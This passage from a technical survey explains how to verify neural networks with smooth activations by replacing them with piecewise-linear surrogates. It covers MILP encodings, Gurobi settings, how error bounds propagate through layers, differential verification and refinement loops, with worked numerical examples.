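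The Remez algorithm can also fit polynomials of higher degree. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses it to replace activations such as sigmoid and GELU in networks that compute on encrypted data. Those polynomials also have a known error, but a solver that needs linear cases cannot use them because they are curved.

### Any chain of segments is a sum of ReLUs

Let g be a continuous piecewise-linear function on the interval from l to u, with breakpoints z₁ < z₂ < … < z_{k−1} and slopes m₀, m₁, …, m_{k−1} from left to right. Then

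g(x) = g(l) + m₀·ReLU(x − l) + Σⱼ (mⱼ − mⱼ₋₁)·ReLU(x − zⱼ),

where j runs from 1 to k − 1. To prove it, note first that both sides equal g(l) at x = l, where every ReLU is zero. Now take any x between zᵢ and zᵢ₊₁. The active ReLUs are the first one and those with j ≤ i, so the slope of the right-hand side is

m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁) = mᵢ.

This is the slope of g on that piece. Two continuous functions that start at the same value and have the same slope on every piece are equal.

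A neuron that computes g(w·h + b) can therefore be replaced by k ordinary ReLU neurons with the same weights w and biases b − l, b − z₁, b − z₂ and so on. The next layer multiplies its original weight by each change of slope to get the new weights, and adds the original weight times g(l) to its bias. The resulting wider ReLU network computes exactly the same function as the chain of segments, so any ReLU verifier can process it without modification. The first of the k neurons is always active because x is never below l, so at most k − 1 need a case split.

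Schwartz and colleagues prove a similar identity that holds for all real x. It uses two opposite ReLUs at the first breakpoint and one binary variable per ReLU, so k pieces need k binary variables. The MILP constraints printed in their appendix omit the shift by zⱼ, so anyone using them has to add it.

As with hard-tanh, the ReLU encoding is convenient but loosens the bounds, because branch-and-bound relaxes each ReLU separately and the errors add up. Suppose x ranges from −5.3 to 5.3 and the sigmoid is approximated by 17 equal segments. At x = 0, where the true output is 0.5, the usual triangle relaxation of the ReLUs allows outputs as high as 0.91, while the smallest convex region containing the same segments allows at most 0.64.

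### How many binary variables

MILP solvers can also encode the chain directly. The big-M encoding selects a segment with one binary variable βᵢ for each, as in the three-piece encoding of hard-tanh. If segment i lies on the line mᵢx + cᵢ, the constraints on the output are

mᵢx + cᵢ − M(1 − βᵢ) ≤ y ≤ mᵢx + cᵢ + M(1 − βᵢ),

with similar constraints that keep x between the ends of the chosen segment. When βᵢ = 1, y has to lie on the line. When βᵢ = 0, the constant M makes the constraint too loose to matter. A large M weakens the linear relaxation and can also cause numerical errors. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, the widely used MILP solver Gurobi by default accepts a binary variable within 0.00001 of a whole number. With M = 1,000, this lets y move 0.01 away from the line, twice the activation error in the sigmoid example.

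An alternative uses a special-ordered set of type 2 (SOS2), a list of variables of which at most two can be nonzero, and those two must be neighbours. Each breakpoint v_p, including the ends of the range, receives a weight λ_p ≥ 0, and the weights sum to 1. The input is x = Σλ_p·v_p and the output is y = Σλ_p·g(v_p). The weights form the SOS2, so the point (x, y) lies on a segment of the chain. Dropping the neighbour rule gives the smallest convex region containing the chain, so the relaxation starts from 0.64 in the example above rather than 0.91.

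A solver can enforce the neighbour rule by branching on the weights, with no binary variables at all, or it can number the segments in binary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, use the second option with a Gray code, in which neighbouring segments differ in one bit. Four segments with breakpoints v₀ to v₄ can have the codes 00, 01, 11 and 10. Each bit then sets some of the weights to zero:

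| Bit | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | λ₃ = λ₄ = 0 | λ₀ = λ₁ = 0 |
| Second | λ₂ = 0 | λ₀ = λ₄ = 0 |

The code 01, for example, leaves only λ₁ and λ₂, which describe the second segment. In general, k segments need log₂ k bits, rounded up.

For a network with 100 smooth neurons whose input ranges cover every segment, the totals are:

| Encoding | Binary variables per neuron | 5 segments | 20 segments |
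|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ReLUs | k − 1 | 400 | 1,900 |
| Big-M, one per segment | k | 500 | 2,000 |
| SOS2, branching on the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SOS2 with a Gray code | log₂ k, rounded up | 300 | 500 |

Going from 5 to 20 equal segments divides the error bound by 16. For 100 neurons, this adds 200 binary variables with the Gray code, compared with 1,500 for either of the first two encodings. Under every encoding, the maximum number of segment combinations rises from 5¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁶⁹) to 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰). The solving time depends on how many of these combinations the solver can rule out together, and a tight relaxation often matters more for that than the number of variables.

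Li and colleagues wanted fewer binary variables mainly because they were targeting special-purpose hardware that can hold only a limited number. On a digit classifier with 64 and 32 hidden neurons, the Gray code needed half as many binary variables as using one per segment and 56% fewer linear constraints, without changing any verdict. They also enclose smooth activations between step functions, whose error shrinks in proportion to the step width, not its square. The sigmoid's slope reaches 1/4, so a flat step that stays within 0.005 of the curve can be only 0.04 wide at the steepest point. The interval from −5.3 to 5.3 would need 265 equal steps instead of 17 segments, or 9 bits per neuron instead of 5.

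Incomplete verifiers usually avoid multiple segments. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* that the number of constraints would grow exponentially as a verifier carried piecewise bounds from layer to layer, so most of these tools use one line above the curve and one below. A MILP encoding keeps separate variables for each neuron, so its size grows only linearly with the number of neurons, and the exponential growth occurs in the search.

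### When the solver makes the replacement itself

A user can give Gurobi the equation y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) directly. Depending on the version and settings, it either solves the problem with the curve itself or silently replaces the curve with line segments. Gurobi's *Nonlinear Constraints* describes both methods.

The static method builds a fixed chain of segments before the search begins and solves an ordinary MILP. The dynamic method, spatial branch-and-bound, encloses the whole curve in a region with straight sides. It then repeatedly splits the range of x and tightens the region on each side until the gap between its bounds is small enough. This method uses no surrogate and resembles the methods that bound a sigmoid directly.

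Gurobi introduced automatic piecewise-linear replacement, the static method, in version 9.0 (November 2019) and the dynamic method in version 11.0 (November 2023). The static method was still the default in version 11 (*FuncNonlinear*), and the dynamic method became the default in version 12 (Gurobi's summary of changes). The same verification script can therefore analyse a surrogate in version 11 and the smooth network in version 12.

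The choice exists only for what Gurobi calls function constraints, which set one variable equal to a listed function of another. Version 13 deprecated them in favour of nonlinear constraints, which always use the dynamic method and can combine several operations. Version 14, released in November 2026, added a new interface for these. The older settings still decide what happens in existing code:

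| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FuncNonlinear | 1 | 1 selects the dynamic method, 0 the static one |
| FuncPieces | 0 | 0 chooses the pieces automatically, currently by relative error; −1 limits the absolute error and −2 the relative error; 1 fixes the width; 2 or more sets the number of equal pieces |
| FuncPieceError | 0.001 | Largest error when FuncPieces is −1 or −2 |
| FuncPieceLength | 0.01 | Width of each piece when FuncPieces is 1 |
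| FuncPieceRatio | −1 | −1 puts the breakpoints on the curve, 0 gives an underestimate and 1 an overestimate |

A user can also override each of these five settings for a single constraint, so checking the global value of FuncNonlinear is not enough.

The static method can produce a false proof. In an example from Gurobi, the equations y = 2x − 1 and y = x² have one common solution, x = 1 and y = 1. If the segments that replace x² have breakpoints at 0.9 and 1.1, the approximation gives y = 1.01 at x = 1, and the solver reports no solution. The gap of 0.01 matches the formula above, 2 × 0.2²/8. Since a verifier treats "no solution" as a proof, the same error in a network could hide a real counterexample.

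Gurobi also offers no direct way to find out how many pieces it created or where they are, according to a reply in *Statistics for Gurobi's piecewise linear approximation*, a thread on its support forum. A reply in another thread, *FuncPieceError not working as expected*, says that the solver never refines the segments during the search, so a large initial error remains until the end. Users who want known breakpoints can supply them through a piecewise-linear constraint, which Gurobi's *Constraints* lists separately from function constraints.

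The dynamic method also has limits. It satisfies each equation only to a tolerance, 0.000001 by default, and small violations can grow when a user splits a formula into steps. In one of Gurobi's examples, which multiplies a fraction by 100,000, the final value is wrong by almost 0.1 although every step is within the tolerance. The supported operations include the sigmoid and tanh, and SiLU is the product of x and a sigmoid, but they don't include the normal distribution function, which exact GELU requires. A user who needs GELU has to write a formula based on tanh, which differs from exact GELU by up to about 0.0005. Unless the deployed network uses the same formula, the solver is again analysing a surrogate, although a smooth one.

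## How errors at single neurons add up across a network

Even if every neuron in a surrogate has an activation error of only 0.005, the surrogate's output can be far from the smooth network's. Each layer multiplies the errors it receives by its weights and then adds its own activation errors. Anyone who relies on the surrogate therefore needs a bound on the output error. Schwartz and colleagues derive one in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* and use it to decide which neurons should get the most segments.

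### One neuron

Let σ be a smooth activation, g the chain of segments that replaces it, and e the activation error. In the smooth network the neuron receives an input z. In the surrogate it receives a slightly different input ẑ, because the earlier layers are also approximations. The two outputs then satisfy

|σ(z) − g(ẑ)| ≤ |σ(z) − σ(ẑ)| + |σ(ẑ) − g(ẑ)| ≤ Λ·|z − ẑ| + e,

where Λ is the steepest slope of σ, in absolute value, over the neuron's input range. The neuron's output error is therefore at most its own activation error plus Λ times the incoming error.

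This holds only if ẑ lies in the range over which e and Λ were computed. A range computed from the smooth network may be too narrow, because errors from earlier layers can push the surrogate's inputs slightly outside it. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* handles this problem for polynomial replacements by including the activation errors of earlier layers when it computes each neuron's range. For piecewise-linear surrogates, it is enough to widen each range by the error bound accumulated so far.

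### The whole network

Let dᵢ be the vector of error bounds on the values that enter layer i. Both networks receive the same input, so d₁ = 0. A weight of −2 can turn an error of 0.01 into one of 0.02 in either direction, so the bound uses absolute weights:

dᵢ₊₁ = Λᵢ ⊙ (|Wᵢ|·dᵢ) + eᵢ,

where Λᵢ and eᵢ list the steepest slopes and activation errors of the layer's neurons. After the last hidden layer, multiplying by the absolute output weights gives the output error bound.

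In a small example, two first-layer neurons each have an activation error of 0.01 and feed one second-layer neuron with weights 3 and −2. The second-layer neuron's activation has a slope of at most 1 and an error of 0.01, and its output weight is 2.

1. The error in the second-layer neuron's input is at most 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.05.
2. The error in its output is at most 1 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.
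3. The error in the network's output is at most 2 × 0.06 = 0.12.

Expanding the calculation gives 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01. The output error bound always has this form, a weighted sum Σ S·e over all neurons, where e bounds the error introduced at a neuron and S is that neuron's sensitivity. Multiplying the absolute weights and steepest slopes along each path from the neuron to the output, then adding the products, gives S.

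### Growth with depth and weight size

Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 10, as with 100 weights of size 0.1, and every activation error is 0.005. Each layer then multiplies the incoming error by up to a = 10Λ. After K hidden layers, the bound on a neuron's output error is 0.005 × (1 + a + a² + … + aᴷ⁻¹).

| Activation | Steepest slope | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
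|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.13 | 5.1 |
| tanh | 1 | 0.055 | 5.6 | 56,000 |
| GELU | 1.13 | 0.061 | 7.9 | 130,000 |

Some of these bounds, such as 5.6, provide no information because two tanh outputs can never differ by more than 2. Halving the weights reduces the 5.6 bound to 0.78. If a is below 1, the error stops growing with depth. For a sigmoid network whose absolute weights add up to 2 at each neuron, a is 0.5 and the bound never exceeds 0.01.

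Using more segments also reduces the bound, because the activation error falls with the square of their number. Reducing the four-layer tanh bound from 5.6 to 0.05 requires activation errors about 110 times smaller, which takes roughly 280 equal segments per neuron instead of 27.

### Why the bound is loose

The true output error is usually much smaller than the bound. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this partly to the bound's use of each neuron's steepest slope, whatever input the neuron receives. A sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at an input of zero but only 0.018 at an input of 4, so it shrinks an incoming error about 14 times as much at 4 as at zero.

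The bound is also loose because it uses the absolute values of the weights, which prevents errors from cancelling. If both first-layer neurons in the example are too high by 0.01, the error in the next neuron's input is 3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.01, not 0.05. The output error is then at most 0.04 instead of 0.12.

The bound also sums every neuron's largest error, although these errors usually occur at different inputs. When the breakpoints lie on the curve, a neuron's activation error is zero at each breakpoint and reaches its maximum at only a few points.

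### Dividing a budget of segments

More segments make the verification problem harder, so it makes sense to put them where they reduce the output error most. Schwartz and colleagues fix the total number of segments B and choose the number p for each neuron to minimise Σ S·e(p). Here e(p) is the smallest activation error achievable with p segments, which the dynamic program in the previous section has already computed for every p.

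This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem. In a knapsack problem, the goal is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In the multiple-choice version, the items are split into groups, and exactly one must come from each group. Each neuron is a group, and each possible number of segments p is an item with weight p and value −S·e(p).

The problem is NP-hard in general, but the weights here are small whole numbers, so a second dynamic program can solve it by going through the neurons one at a time and recording the best total value for each remaining budget. Its running time is proportional to the product of B, the number of neurons, and the number of choices per neuron. Schwartz and colleagues instead used an integer programming solver in their experiments.

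In the three-neuron example, the sensitivities are 6, 4 and 2. Suppose a neuron with p segments has an activation error of 0.16/p², and the budget is 12 segments. Giving every neuron 4 segments makes each error 0.01 and the bound 0.12, as before. The best division is 5, 4 and 3 segments, which lowers the bound to 0.114, an improvement of only 5%.

The improvement is small because a neuron's error falls quickly as it gets more segments. When errors follow this 1/p² rule, the best number of segments grows only with the cube root of the sensitivity, so a neuron 1,000 times as sensitive as another should get about 10 times as many segments. Allocation therefore matters most when neurons differ greatly in sensitivity or in the shape of their activation functions.

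### Carrying the errors into the MILP

The final verification step does not use the output error bound at all. Instead, Schwartz and colleagues give each neuron a slack variable s, which represents its unknown approximation error:

y = g(x) + s,  −e ≤ s ≤ e.

Any computation of the smooth network satisfies these constraints, with s equal to the gap σ(x) − g(x) at each neuron. The MILP's minimum and maximum outputs therefore bound the smooth network's outputs from below and above. The slack variables are continuous, so they add no binary variables.

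This method can give a tighter result than adding the output error bound to the surrogate's range, because the solver uses the slope of the selected segment and the actual signs of the weights. Suppose one neuron feeds two others with equal weights, and the output subtracts one of these from the other. If both are on segments with the same slope, the first neuron's error cancels in the MILP, while the output error bound counts it twice.

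Errors from different neurons do not cancel in this way, because the solver can choose each slack variable separately. In the three-neuron example, it can set the first-layer slacks to 0.01 and −0.01, which again gives an input error of 0.05.

MILP and SMT solvers can handle the slack variables directly. Verifiers that propagate bounds from layer to layer would need changes to their code.

### Tests on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

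Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), in which each connection has its own learned function of one variable and each neuron adds the results. The test networks built these functions from weighted sums of bell-shaped curves. Because the functions differ between connections, uneven allocation can help KANs more than it can help networks that use the same sigmoid or GELU everywhere.

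The tests compared optimised allocation with interval arithmetic and with uniform allocation, which gives every function the same number of segments. Both allocations used the same total number of segments. The table shows the width of the computed output range, with an average of 5 segments per function and each input varying by up to 0.01 either side of zero. A narrower range is better. For networks with several outputs, the table gives the largest width among the first five outputs.

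| What the network computes | Parameters | Intervals | Uniform | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²) | 30 | 2.958 | 2.958 | 2.672 |
| x₁x₂ | 60 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| A spherical harmonic | 140 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Solution of a heat equation | 420 | 1.852 | 1.852 | 1.814 |
| A function of 100 inputs | 1,010 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| Knee angle, from prosthesis sensors | 3,616 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
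| Weather forecast | 22,272 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

Optimised allocation gave a range 1% to 31% narrower than uniform allocation on ten of the 13 networks with reported widths, and tied on one. On the other two, the product x₁x₂ and the knee-angle network, it gave a wider range than both uniform allocation and interval arithmetic, and the same happened when the inputs varied by up to 0.1.

Minimising the output error bound may not minimise the width that the MILP computes. A KAN can calculate x₁x₂ from the identity 2x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂², which depends on large terms cancelling. If the trained network relies on similar cancellation, using sensitivities based on absolute weights could put the segments in the wrong places.

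All the ranges are very wide for such small input regions. The first function in the table varies by only about 0.06 over its region, yet even the optimised range has a width of 2.672. Allowing the inputs to vary ten times as much widened the ranges by at most about 35%, so most of the width at 0.01 probably comes from activation error.

A likely cause is that the segments have to cover every input each function could receive over a much larger region, so few of them cover the inputs from the small region. Schwartz and colleagues fit the segments once per network so that they can reuse them for many properties. Refitting them for each region would take more time but should give tighter ranges.

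The largest network in the study had 53,200 parameters and predicted voltages and power flows in an electricity grid. With either allocation, the solver reached its 1,000-second limit per MILP for all but the smallest numbers of segments. This network has 6,656 learned functions, compared with 2,784 in the weather network. The study did not include ordinary sigmoid, tanh or GELU networks, and it did not measure how much the output error bound exceeds the true error.

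### Bounding the difference directly

Differential verification can also bound the output error. It works through two similar networks layer by layer and bounds the difference between matching neurons, keeping track of signs where possible.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced the method for ReLU networks with the same structure but slightly different weights, such as a network and its compressed version. They show that bounding each network separately and subtracting the ranges can greatly overestimate the difference between their outputs. If one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, with x between −1 and 1, their output ranges are −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2. Subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1, but the real difference, 0.1x, is at most 0.1. The general verifiers they tried could not prove even that two identical networks have the same outputs, while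 ReluDiff did so in less than a second.

If the networks have weights W and W′ and the previous layer's outputs are h and h′, the difference between their next inputs is

W′h′ − Wh = (W′ − W)h′ + W(h′ − h).

A surrogate keeps the smooth network's weights, so W′ − W is zero and only W(h′ − h) remains. New differences arise only at the activations. The calculation is the same as in the output error bound, but without the absolute values.

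When a ReLU could be either active or inactive, ReluDiff often has to replace the difference between the two networks at that neuron with a fixed interval, which loses how the difference depends on the inputs. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead bounds the difference with sloping planes, which preserve some of this dependence. It also introduces variables for the differences at some hidden neurons, so an error that reaches the output by several paths can partly cancel. In its example, a small network has two inputs between −2 and 2, and the second network rounds the first one's weights to whole numbers.

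| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, planes and hidden variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The gains were also large on trained networks. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while none of the general verifiers proved more than 413. Paulsen and colleagues compared NeuroDiff with an improved version of ReluDiff on a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, whose weights they had shortened from 32 to 16 bits. When each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 grey levels, the average bound from a single pass was 3.80 with the improved ReluDiff and 1.30 with NeuroDiff. On the ACAS Xu networks, with a permitted difference of 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 cases and the improved ReluDiff proved 91.

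*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) introduced a faster tool, VeryDiff. It represents the possible differences as a zonotope, which is a star whose coefficients can each vary independently between −1 and 1. VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu cases, compared with 121 for NeuroDiff, and 457 digit-classifier cases, compared with 410. In a separate comparison on digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 352 cases, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 175.

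The advantage can shrink as the two networks' weights become less similar. Differential reasoning also slowed VeryDiff down when it checked whether two classifiers always choose the same class. If two classes are almost tied in one network, even a tiny difference between the networks can change which class is chosen, so a tight bound on that difference doesn't show whether they agree. Requiring agreement only when the original network is confident avoids this problem.

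### Differential verification of smooth networks

ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and the original VeryDiff handle only ReLU networks. *DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to recurrent networks with sigmoid and tanh activations. Its bounds were on average 2.73 times as accurate as those of POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks. But the two networks in each pair use the same smooth activations and differ only in their weights, so DiffRNN does not compare a smooth network with its surrogate.

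*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* extends VeryDiff to bound the difference between a GELU network and a copy that replaces the activations with polynomials rather than piecewise-linear functions.

At each neuron, the method uses both the smallest and the largest slope of the smooth activation over the relevant input range. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, a sigmoid's slope lies between 0.197 and 0.25. The sigmoid therefore turns an incoming difference of 0.05 into a difference between 0.0098 and 0.0125, and the method widens this interval by the activation error on each side. The earlier bound allows any difference from −0.0125 to 0.0125 before adding the activation error.

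The table shows the verified bounds for some of the GELU networks over their entire input space. The output ranges come from running the networks on a dataset.

| Network | Polynomial degree | Output range | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 neurons | 119 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 119 | −40.3 to 16.7 | 0.046 |
| Smaller CIFAR-10 network | 119 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 26.98 |
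| Smaller CIFAR-10 network | 247 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Larger CIFAR-10 network | 247 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 |

For digits, the six-layer network's bound was about 150 times as large as the four-layer network's. The bound for the larger CIFAR-10 network was more than half its output range, which is too large for most purposes. Much smaller input regions, such as those used for local robustness, should give tighter bounds.

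The formula for each neuron uses only the slopes of the smooth activation and the size of the activation error, so it would work equally well for line segments. But none of the four tools has been tested on a smooth network and its piecewise-linear surrogate. The bounds in the table would probably be hard to match with line segments, because polynomials approximate GELU much more efficiently. Keeping the activation error to one millionth between −3 and 3 would take about 1,900 equal segments per neuron.

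## When a property proved on the surrogate holds for the smooth network

A property proved on a surrogate also holds for the smooth network if the surrogate satisfies it by at least the output error bound. If the margin is smaller, the smooth network may or may not satisfy the property, and the verifier usually needs a more accurate surrogate to find out.

### The transfer rule

Let f be the smooth network and f̂ its surrogate. Suppose the output error bound is δ, so that |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ δ for every input x in the region. The property requires an output of at least c, and the surrogate's margin m is its smallest output over the region minus c. If m ≥ δ, the smooth network satisfies the property too, because for every x in the region

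f(x) ≥ f̂(x) − δ ≥ c + m − δ ≥ c.

The same argument with the signs reversed covers properties that set an upper limit.

The three-neuron network in the previous section had an output error bound of 0.12. Suppose its output must be at least 0.5. If the surrogate's smallest output is 0.80, the margin is 0.30 and the smooth network's output is at least 0.68, so the proof transfers. If the surrogate's smallest output is 0.60, the margin is 0.10 and the smooth network's output could be as low as 0.48, so the proof doesn't transfer.

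Doubling the number of segments divides each activation error by about four, which lowers the bound to 0.03. The finer surrogate is a different network, so the verifier has to compute its margin again. If the margin is still close to 0.10, it now exceeds the bound, and the property holds for the smooth network.

Local robustness depends on the lead of the correct class over another class, which is the difference between their logits. If each logit can be wrong by up to δ, the lead can be wrong by up to 2δ. Bounding the lead directly usually gives a tighter bound. Suppose a neuron with an error of at most 0.01 feeds the two logits with weights 2 and 1.5. Bounding the logits separately gives an error of 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035, but the neuron's error changes the lead by at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Properties about probabilities need a further step, because softmax changes the size of the error.

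### Proved, refuted or undecided

A counterexample on the surrogate may be spurious, meaning that the smooth network satisfies the property at that input. If the surrogate's output there is below c by more than δ, the smooth network's output must also be below c. Otherwise, checking the counterexample requires running the smooth network on that input, which takes almost no time. This check is also worth doing when the surrogate satisfies the property by a small margin, because the input with the smallest surrogate output may violate the property on the smooth network.

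| Surrogate's margin m | Result for the smooth network |
|---|---|
| m ≥ δ | Proved |
| m < −δ | Refuted, and the surrogate's worst input is a true counterexample |
| −δ ≤ m < δ | Refuted if the smooth network violates the property at the surrogate's worst input, otherwise undecided |

Let M be the smooth network's margin. The two networks' outputs differ by at most δ, so M and the surrogate's margin m do too. If M is at least 2δ, then m is at least δ and the verifier proves the property. If M is below −2δ, then m is below −δ and the verifier finds a true counterexample. The method is therefore exact for every property with M outside the band from −2δ to 2δ. With δ = 0.12, this band runs from −0.24 to 0.24, and doubling the number of segments shrinks it to between −0.06 and 0.06.

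Nobody knows M in advance, so the natural procedure is to keep doubling the number of segments until the verifier reaches an answer. Starting from an error bound of 0.12, a property with M = 0.001 needs at most four doublings, or 16 times as many segments. If M is not zero, this always ends in principle, but the solver may run out of time first.

If the margin M is exactly zero, refinement may never end. In the earlier example σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1, a surrogate g with symmetrical breakpoints satisfies g(x) + g(−x) = 1 for every x, just as the sigmoid does, so its margin is zero. The output error bound adds up the errors of both neurons and is positive for any number of segments, so it always exceeds the margin. This example is easy to settle by other means, and *Verisig* includes a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about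 their weights. Whether verification is decidable for deeper networks in general is the open problem that Isac and colleagues connected to the exponential function.

Even an undecided result is informative, because verifying the surrogate always shows that the smooth network satisfies the property, that its output at a known input is below c + 2δ, or both. In many applications, an input this close to a violation is reason enough to change the network or add a safeguard.

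### Refining the surrogate after each false counterexample

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) automated the choice of precision and built the approximation error into the surrogate. Their networks have one hidden layer of sigmoids, and the property is that the output stays between two limits.

They divide the sigmoid's input axis into steps of width p and allow a range of outputs on each step, much like Albarghouthi's encoding in the first section. The range extends from the sigmoid's value at the left end of the step to p/4 above it, which covers the sigmoid over the whole step because its slope is at most 1/4. For example, with p = 0.5 and an input between 0 and 0.5, the output may be anything from 0.5 to 0.625, while the sigmoid reaches 0.622. Any proof therefore also holds for the smooth network, without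 a separate error bound. The slack variables of Schwartz and colleagues have the same effect.

Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, repeats four steps:

1. Build the surrogate for the current value of p.
2. Use HySAT, an SMT solver, to search for a violation. If there is none, report that the network is safe.
3. If HySAT returns a small box of inputs that may contain a violation, run the smooth network on the midpoint of the box. If the output is outside the limits, report that the network is unsafe.
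4. Otherwise, divide p by 1.1 and start again.

The midpoint test can miss a true violation elsewhere in the box, but the method is still sound because the tool then refines the surrogate and searches again.

Computer scientists call the general strategy counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a loop that checks each counterexample against the real system and uses the false ones to refine the model. When NeVer finds a false counterexample, it narrows every step by the same factor. A more selective method could narrow only the steps that produced the false counterexample.

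When the network is unsafe, the loop may not find a true counterexample. HySAT returns any violation it finds in the surrogate, not the worst one, so it could keep returning inputs where the smooth network is just inside the limits. If the surrogate has an error bound δ, the solution is to search for an input where the surrogate violates a limit by more than δ. Any such input is a true counterexample, and one exists whenever the smooth network violates a limit by more than 2δ.

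#### The robot-arm study

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on a network that predicts one coordinate of the tip of a PUMA 500 robot arm from the angles of the arm's six joints. The network has three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. Pulina and Tacchella checked whether the predictions also stay in this range, and widened the limits when the predictions did not.

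| Limits (m) | Result | Rounds | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | Unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | Unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | Unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | Safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | Safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | Safe | 1 | 0.80 |

The network's largest prediction in either direction is therefore between 0.550 and 0.575 metres. The limits closest to this value took the most rounds, as expected from the undecided band. The initial steps of width 0.5 were narrow enough at ±0.600, but NeVer had to reduce the width to about 0.19 at ±0.575.

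For the limits ±0.650, the widest steps (p = 0.5) were already sufficient, so starting with narrower ones would have wasted a lot of time. HySAT took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and almost 27 hours with p = 0.005. The long runtimes are partly due to the surrogate's use of flat steps, which have to be much narrower than sloping segments for the same error.

Pulina and Tacchella also used the false counterexamples to improve the network. Each time HySAT returned one, they added that input and the network's own output to the training data and retrained the network. NeVer then proved that the retrained network's predictions stayed within ±0.450 metres, but this proof doesn't cover the original network.

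These networks were tiny, and the approach was difficult to scale with the solvers of the time. In *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, Tacchella (2011) found that the resulting formulas were hard for state-of-the-art SMT solvers. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) then evaluated such solvers more extensively on the same kind of problem. In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote that the earlier specialised tools were limited to networks such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

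Later work uses the same loop for other kinds of surrogate. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* replaces a large network with a smaller one, built so that any property proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, the method adjusts the smaller network and tries again. Schwartz and colleagues suggest a loop that gradually increases the total number of segments but do not implement it.

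### ReLU networks above and below the smooth one

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) encloses a smooth network between two ReLU networks, a lower one whose output never exceeds the smooth network's and an upper one whose output is never below it. If the lower network's output is at least c throughout the region, so is the smooth network's. If the upper network's output is below c at some input, so is the smooth network's, and that input is a true counterexample. An ordinary ReLU verifier can make both checks without slack variables or a separate error bound.

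Their theorem applies to feedforward networks whose activations are continuous, piecewise differentiable and non-decreasing, such as sigmoid and tanh. For any tolerance ε > 0 and any box of inputs, there are a lower and an upper ReLU network within ε of the smooth network throughout the box. Both have as many layers as the original, and the proof includes a method for building them.

#### Construction

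The construction begins with interval arithmetic, which gives an input range for each neuron. It splits this range wherever the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, then divides the parts into smaller intervals. On each interval it draws two chains:

- One chain consists of two chords, which join the ends of the interval to the point on the curve above or below its midpoint.
- The other chain consists of the tangents at the two ends, which meet somewhere in between.

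The chords lie above the curve and the tangents below it where the curve bends upwards, and the reverse holds where it bends downwards. If the interval has width h and the second derivative is at most D in absolute value, the chords stay within D·h²/32 of the curve and the tangents within D·h²/8.

For example, the sigmoid bends downwards between 0 and 2. The lower chain is made of chords joining the points (0, 0.5), (1, 0.731) and (2, 0.881). The upper chain is made of the tangents at 0 and 2, which have slopes of 0.25 and 0.105 and meet near x = 1.18. At x = 0.5, the lower chain is 0.616, the sigmoid 0.622 and the upper chain 0.625.

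Each chain is a sum of ReLUs, as an earlier section showed. The remaining task is to connect the layers so that the whole network is a bound, which depends on the signs of the weights. Suppose a neuron computes σ(3p − 2q), where p and q are outputs of the previous layer. Its input is largest when p is large and q is small, so the upper network computes 3p₊ − 2q₋, where p₊ is the upper bound on p and q₋ the lower bound on q. It then applies the upper chain σ₊. The result is an upper bound because

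σ(3p − 2q) ≤ σ(3p₊ − 2q₋) ≤ σ₊(3p₊ − 2q₋).

The lower network uses the lower bound on p, the upper bound on q and the lower chain. Each bounding network may therefore need both an upper and a lower version of the earlier neurons, which can double its size before counting the extra segments.

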